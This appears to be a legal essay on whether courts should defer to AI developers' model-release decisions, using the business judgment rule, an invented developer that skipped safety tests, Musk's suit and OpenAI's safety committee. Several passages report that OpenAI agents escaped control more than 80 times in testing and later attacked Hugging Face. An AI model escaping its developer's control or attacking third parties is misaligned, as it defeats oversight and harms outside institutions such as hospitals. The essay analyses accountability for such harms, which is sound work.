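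These terms change which costs count. If they applied to the invented developer, its directors could not justify skipping the tests by citing the $40 million saved for shareholders. The $50 million that users would lose by waiting would still count, because users are part of humanity, but it is less than the $80 million of expected harm that the tests would prevent. Under the Hand formula, skipping the tests was reasonable because the company's and users' costs together came to $90 million. A director might argue that the $40 million should still count because the company would otherwise have spent it on the mission.

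The mission is also broad enough to support opposite decisions about a release. A director could argue that a fast release benefits humanity because a rival's model would be worse. The memorandum doesn't state how closely a judge should examine such an argument. It does hold the nonprofit's directors to Delaware's duties of loyalty and care, so a court would probably defer to a director who considered only the mission and misjudged the danger. The corporation's charter forbids considering profit, and the court would have no reason to defer to her on whether she had done so.

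These terms bind only OpenAI and the attorney general, so the hospitals could not sue under them. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

#### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's suit might have shown how a court reviews OpenAI leaders' loyalty to the company's mission. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders "stole a charity" when they created a for-profit business. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted more than $130 billion paid to the nonprofit, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, removed, and the restructuring reversed.

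Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended in May 2026 without a ruling on any of this. After a three-week trial, an advisory jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that the cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Musk objected that the court had ruled only on "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

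#### The states' response to the Hugging Face attack

Delaware's attorney general has since served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. California's attorney general sued on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the corporation, and relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman answered that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

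The business judgment rule should not apply because California brought these claims for the public, not for OpenAI's shareholders. OpenAI would have to dispute either the danger or its own responsibility for it.

### The case for trusting a release decision

Developers would need a new rule if they wanted courts to defer to them in suits by injured people. The argument for one would borrow the usual reasons for the business judgment rule, several of which Judge Ralph Winter gave in *Joy v. North* (1982):

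- Judges lack the expertise to review the decision.
- Hindsight makes a bad outcome look foreseeable.
- Fear of liability delays useful products.
- The people who bear the risk chose it.

If all four are true of a release, a court should uphold any release that the company made honestly and on adequate information.

#### Judges lack expertise

"The judges are not business experts," the Michigan Supreme Court wrote in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), and judges today know even less about evaluating AI models. But the people who decided to release the model may not be experts either. In the invented case, the company released the model over the objection of the evaluator, who understood the tests. Deferring to the company would mean siding with executives and directors against the specialist whose knowledge was supposed to justify the deference.

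A developer could fairly reply that executives hear from many specialists who disagree, and that a trial gives too much weight to the one who turned out to be right. A court can address this by asking how the company resolved the disagreement. In other technical cases, such as those about aircraft design, the law doesn't presume that the manufacturer was right.

#### Hindsight

Hindsight can change people's judgment of whether a precaution was needed. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologist Kim Kamin and the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About three-quarters of those who considered the question in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants heard that the city had taken no precautions and that a flood had followed, and most called the city negligent. Warning them about hindsight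 made no significant difference.

Rachlinski and two colleagues found in 2001 that federal magistrate judges also showed hindsight bias. So a developer that had made a reasonable decision could lose in court just because it was unlucky. California's complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", but lawyers wrote that four months after the attack.

Deference would reduce this unfairness, but it would also protect developers whose decisions looked bad at the time. Relying on evidence from before the harm is a more precise remedy. The invented developer's six-week requirement and the evaluator's objection both predate the attack, so neither depends on hindsight. Similarly, OpenAI's internal alerts in June are better evidence of what it could foresee than anything written after July.

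Just as hindsight can distort a court's view of the risk, executives who have set a launch date and expect the launch to succeed may underestimate the danger. A rule of deference would leave that error uncorrected.

#### Delay

The worry about excessive caution is well founded for directors. A director who owns 0.1% of a company gains $200,000 if a release succeeds and adds $200 million to the company's value. If she could be personally liable for billions of dollars when a release fails, she would vote against many releases that were worth making.

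The same argument is weaker for the company, which keeps the whole $200 million. It still applies to some extent, because a developer collects only part of the benefit its model creates for other people. Caution about releasing models could even make the public less safe. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that distributing AI broadly lets more of the world help build defences against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They compared this with making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws.

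The reasonable care standard already lets a court weigh these benefits. Car makers had no general right to deference on design, and the threat of lawsuits forced them to improve their cars.

Developers can argue that an unpredictable standard deters even careful companies, since they can't know in advance how much care a jury will require. The best response is a clearer standard, because deference would make outcomes predictable mainly by making plaintiffs lose.

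#### Consent and limited losses

Shareholders choose to invest in a company. They can sell their shares, vote on its directors and limit their losses from one board's mistake by investing in many companies. The hospitals in the invented case had none of these options. They didn't choose the developer, may never have used its model and would not have shared in its profits.

Shareholders cannot lose more than their company is worth. If a disaster caused $20 billion in harm and a developer worth $5 billion had to pay as much as it could, its shareholders would lose at most $5 billion. That difference affects what a sensible board would do.

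| | Expected loss after two weeks of tests | Expected loss after six weeks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Society | $200 million | $120 million | $80 million |

The extra four weeks of testing cost $40 million but save shareholders only $20 million, so an honest, well-informed board with no conflict of interest would skip them if it cared only about shareholders. The business judgment rule would rightly protect that board from a suit by its shareholders, because its decision left them $20 million better off. But the same decision left society $40 million worse off, even after counting the savings on testing. A court that deferred to the company in the hospitals' suit would be approving a calculation that ignored most of the hospitals' loss.

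The company's reputation doesn't change the result, because shareholders' total loss is still limited to $5 billion, but its size does. At the same probabilities, shareholders would want the tests if the company were worth more than $10 billion. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time of Musk's trial, according to CBS News, so its shareholders would bear all of a $20 billion judgment. For the largest developers, the gap would reappear only if the harm exceeded the company's value, as in a severe pandemic.

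Diversified investors might want the tests anyway, because they also own shares in businesses that the attack would hurt. But Delaware law doesn't require a company's directors to protect its investors' other holdings. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm Meta did to its shareholders' other investments. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company.

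New limits on liability would widen the gap. Delaware has drafted legislation for an experiment with companies operated by AI. The companies could be sued, but their owners would have some protection. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) quotes State Representative Frank Burns saying this would "encourage riskier models to be used".

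Even if the public accepts the risks of AI in return for its benefits, that need not excuse a careless developer. People accept the risks of traffic and can still sue a careless driver. The argument that people chose the risk is more plausible for a user who knowingly signs up for an experimental model, and courts already have defences against claims by people who knowingly accepted a danger. Those defences would not apply to a claim by a hospital harmed by a model it had never heard of.

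### When nobody understands the risk

Poor understanding of AI can seem to support arguments both for and against deference. A judge knows less than the developer, which suggests that courts should defer. But the developer doesn't know how likely a catastrophe is either, so there may be little expert judgment to defer to.

How much a court should defer depends on the question in dispute. A developer usually knows much more than a court about what its model did in tests and how its safeguards work. It has less of an advantage in predicting whether criminals will attack hospitals, which police and security agencies may understand better. It has no special knowledge of how much danger hospitals should have to accept so that other people can benefit. A court could reasonably trust the developer's account of a test and still reject its view that the remaining risk was acceptable.

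The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and they can learn from feedback, as is true for firefighters and chess players. A developer quickly learns whether a model refuses a harmful request, but gets almost no feedback on its own estimate that a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If that estimate were right for each of fifty releases, there would still be about a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) that none caused a disaster. A record without disasters is therefore weak evidence that a developer judges rare risks well.

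When a court refuses to review a release decision, the injured people bear the loss. This is true even when the court can't estimate the risk any better than the developer, and review may seem to add only expense. Leaving the loss with them might be fair if nobody could have learned more about the risk, but it is much less fair if the developer could have, because the developer would then benefit from its own ignorance. The invented developer could have learned more from four more weeks of tests, so its uncertainty at launch is a poor reason to trust it.

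### The comparison with medicine

Medicine is the main field in which American courts have let a profession largely set its own standard of care. A patient who sues normally needs another doctor to testify that the treatment fell below accepted practice. A developer might ask for similar deference, arguing that its work is at least as technical.

This trust is easier to justify in medicine because doctors see the results of most treatments. They also treat patients who have come to them for help, and owe those patients their loyalty. A frontier developer releasing a model has no such relationship with the hospitals that an attacker using the model may target.

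Patients also have to agree to treatment, and in many states doctors cannot decide how much to tell patients about it. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that a doctor must disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider important, regardless of what other doctors normally disclose. The court treated accepting a risk as the patient's choice, but outsiders who face a risk from an AI model cannot make that choice.

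Courts sometimes reject medical custom altogether. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma and sued the eye doctors who had not tested her for it until she was 32. Doctors did not usually test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held the doctors negligent anyway, because the test was cheap and harmless and the damage was irreversible. Critics have attacked the decision for ignoring the harm from false alarms, and few courts have followed it. Its reasoning still applies well to a rare, irreversible harm that is easy to test for. A $40 million evaluation is not cheap, so the outcome of the invented case would depend on the size of the possible harm.

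Developers would also be asking for a kind of deference that American courts have become less willing to give doctors. In 2000 the law professor Philip Peters counted a dozen states that had expressly refused to be bound by medical custom, and at least nine others that described the standard in terms of reasonable care.

### Intermediate standards

A court could take a middle course between accepting a developer's judgment and deciding everything again. It could defer only when the developer had followed a good process, or only when the possible harm was modest. Whichever approach it takes, the court needs a way to handle a developer that does everything the rule requires and still releases a model recklessly.

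#### Gadinis's social business judgment standard

On the day Musk's suit ended, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argued in *Fortune*'s *Musk vs. Altman* (2026) that the trial had focused on the wrong question. Musk and Altman had each presented himself as the person who would keep AI safe, he wrote, while the important rules were being written inside companies. He doubted that a company's legal form could enforce its mission. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on a Friday in November 2023, and by Monday, in Gadinis's account, Microsoft and about 700 employees had reversed the decision.

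He proposed a "social business judgment standard", under which the law would require companies to make safety decisions through a proper process. It has three parts. *Policy choice* requires a company to adopt its safety policy through a structured and transparent process that records the expert advice, the names of the decision-makers and their reasons. *Organized action* makes senior officers responsible for carrying out the policy when a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it. *Monitoring* requires the company to audit its own compliance and report to a board committee with the independence and expertise to act.

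The standard would demand more of directors than the business judgment rule does. The invented developer would probably fail it, because it did not follow its own policy and gave the board one page. Gadinis does not explain how closely a court would examine the company's reasons, or whether a company that met the standard would have a defence against injured people. If the company had that defence, the standard would be weaker than reasonable care.

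A developer could satisfy all three parts of the standard and still be reckless. Suppose it had consulted experts, adopted a two-week testing policy, put a senior officer in charge and audited the results. It might correctly state in its written reasons that four more weeks of testing would cost shareholders $40 million and save them $20 million. Despite the excellent process, the decision would still expose hospitals to a risk worth preventing. The standard would work better if developers had to count harm to outsiders in full in their reasons, and if a court could reject a conclusion that did not follow from those reasons.

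#### Compulsory safety committees

A law could require every frontier developer to have a board committee with the power to stop a release. OpenAI's committee is the best available example, and the evidence about it is mixed. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

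Later testimony in Musk's trial partly answers him. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, said it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, welcomed this evidence but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed when or why the committee used its powers.

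The group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. The committee's power to halt dangerous work is useful only if it learns about the danger in time, and it is not known whether anyone told it about the agents' earlier escapes before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

Another difficulty is independence, because the nonprofit and the corporation share most of their directors, although the safety committee's chair is barred from the corporation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and became the second of its eleven directors who doesn't sit on both boards, according to the critical website *OpenAI Report Card*. The terms with California required a second such director within a year.

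A committee could approve a reckless release because managers gave it a misleading summary, or because its members shared the managers' optimism. If the invented developer had sent its one-page summary to a committee instead of the full board, the result might have been the same. A committee that must ignore shareholders' profits on safety matters, as OpenAI's terms require, has an advantage over Gadinis's standard because it could not justify skipping the tests by the $20 million saved. But it would still need enough information to recognise the $80 million of harm to other people.

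#### Less deference for greater harm

Courts could instead examine a release more closely as the possible harm grows or becomes harder to reverse. Company law already does something similar for takeovers. Under *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), directors who resist a takeover must show that they had reasonable grounds to see a threat and that their response was reasonable in relation to it. The Delaware Supreme Court created this test because it thought the ordinary presumption was too generous when directors might put keeping their own jobs ahead of shareholders' interests. A developer's interests similarly differ from those of outsiders when the harm could exceed its assets.

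The Hand formula already makes the size of the harm matter. A sliding standard would add a rule for dealing with doubt. Suppose that credible experts think the missing tests would reduce the chance of harm by anything from 0.05 to 1 percentage point. For modest harms, a court might accept any estimate in that range, including the lowest. For catastrophic ones, it might require the developer to justify its decision on the highest. The $40 million tests are then necessary if the possible loss exceeds

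- $80 billion on the lowest estimate, since 0.05% of $80 billion is $40 million
- $4 billion on the highest, since 1% of $4 billion is $40 million

At $20 billion, the choice of estimate decides the case. A deferential court would excuse the developer, and a strict one would not.

Courts have a separate reason to be strict about releases that cannot be undone, such as publishing a model's weights. If a developer releases a model through an API, a court could defer more to the developer at launch and then examine how the developer responded to warnings. The court could review a decision to publish weights more strictly from the start.

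If courts reviewed releases more strictly when the possible harm was greater, somebody would always be willing to predict a catastrophe. A court would have to insist on credible evidence, such as a test in which the model broke into a replica network, so it would still have to judge science it may not understand. Hindsight would also affect the level of review, because after an attack on hospitals nobody would call the possible harm modest. Judges would need to set that level by what the developer could have foreseen on the day of release.

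This standard is harder for a reckless developer to satisfy than one based only on process, because the court examines the decision itself. But a developer could try to keep the court's deference by not looking for large harms. Courts could discourage this by treating a danger listed in the developer's framework as serious until the developer has tested for it.

#### What the invented developer would do

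The protection a standard offers also affects whether a developer runs the tests at all. The figures below assume that, without protection, the developer would certainly lose in court after a disaster and pay everything it had. They include the $40 million cost of the tests but not the small cost of committees and paperwork.

| Rule in a suit by the hospitals | Company's expected cost after two weeks | Company's expected cost after six weeks | Cheaper choice |
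|---|---|---|---|
| Court defers to any honest, informed decision | $0 | $40 million | Skip the tests |
| Court defers if a committee approved the release and recorded reasons | $0 | $40 million | Skip the tests |
| Company pays whatever care it took | $50 million | $70 million | Skip the tests |
| Court protects the company only if it completed the six weeks | $50 million | $40 million | Run the tests |

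Closer review after a disaster cannot make the company pay more than $5 billion, so the threat of closer review alone does not persuade it to test. Legal protection persuades the company only if it must run the tests to qualify. Someone other than the developer would also need to decide which tests count, because a developer that could choose them would promise only two weeks of testing next time.
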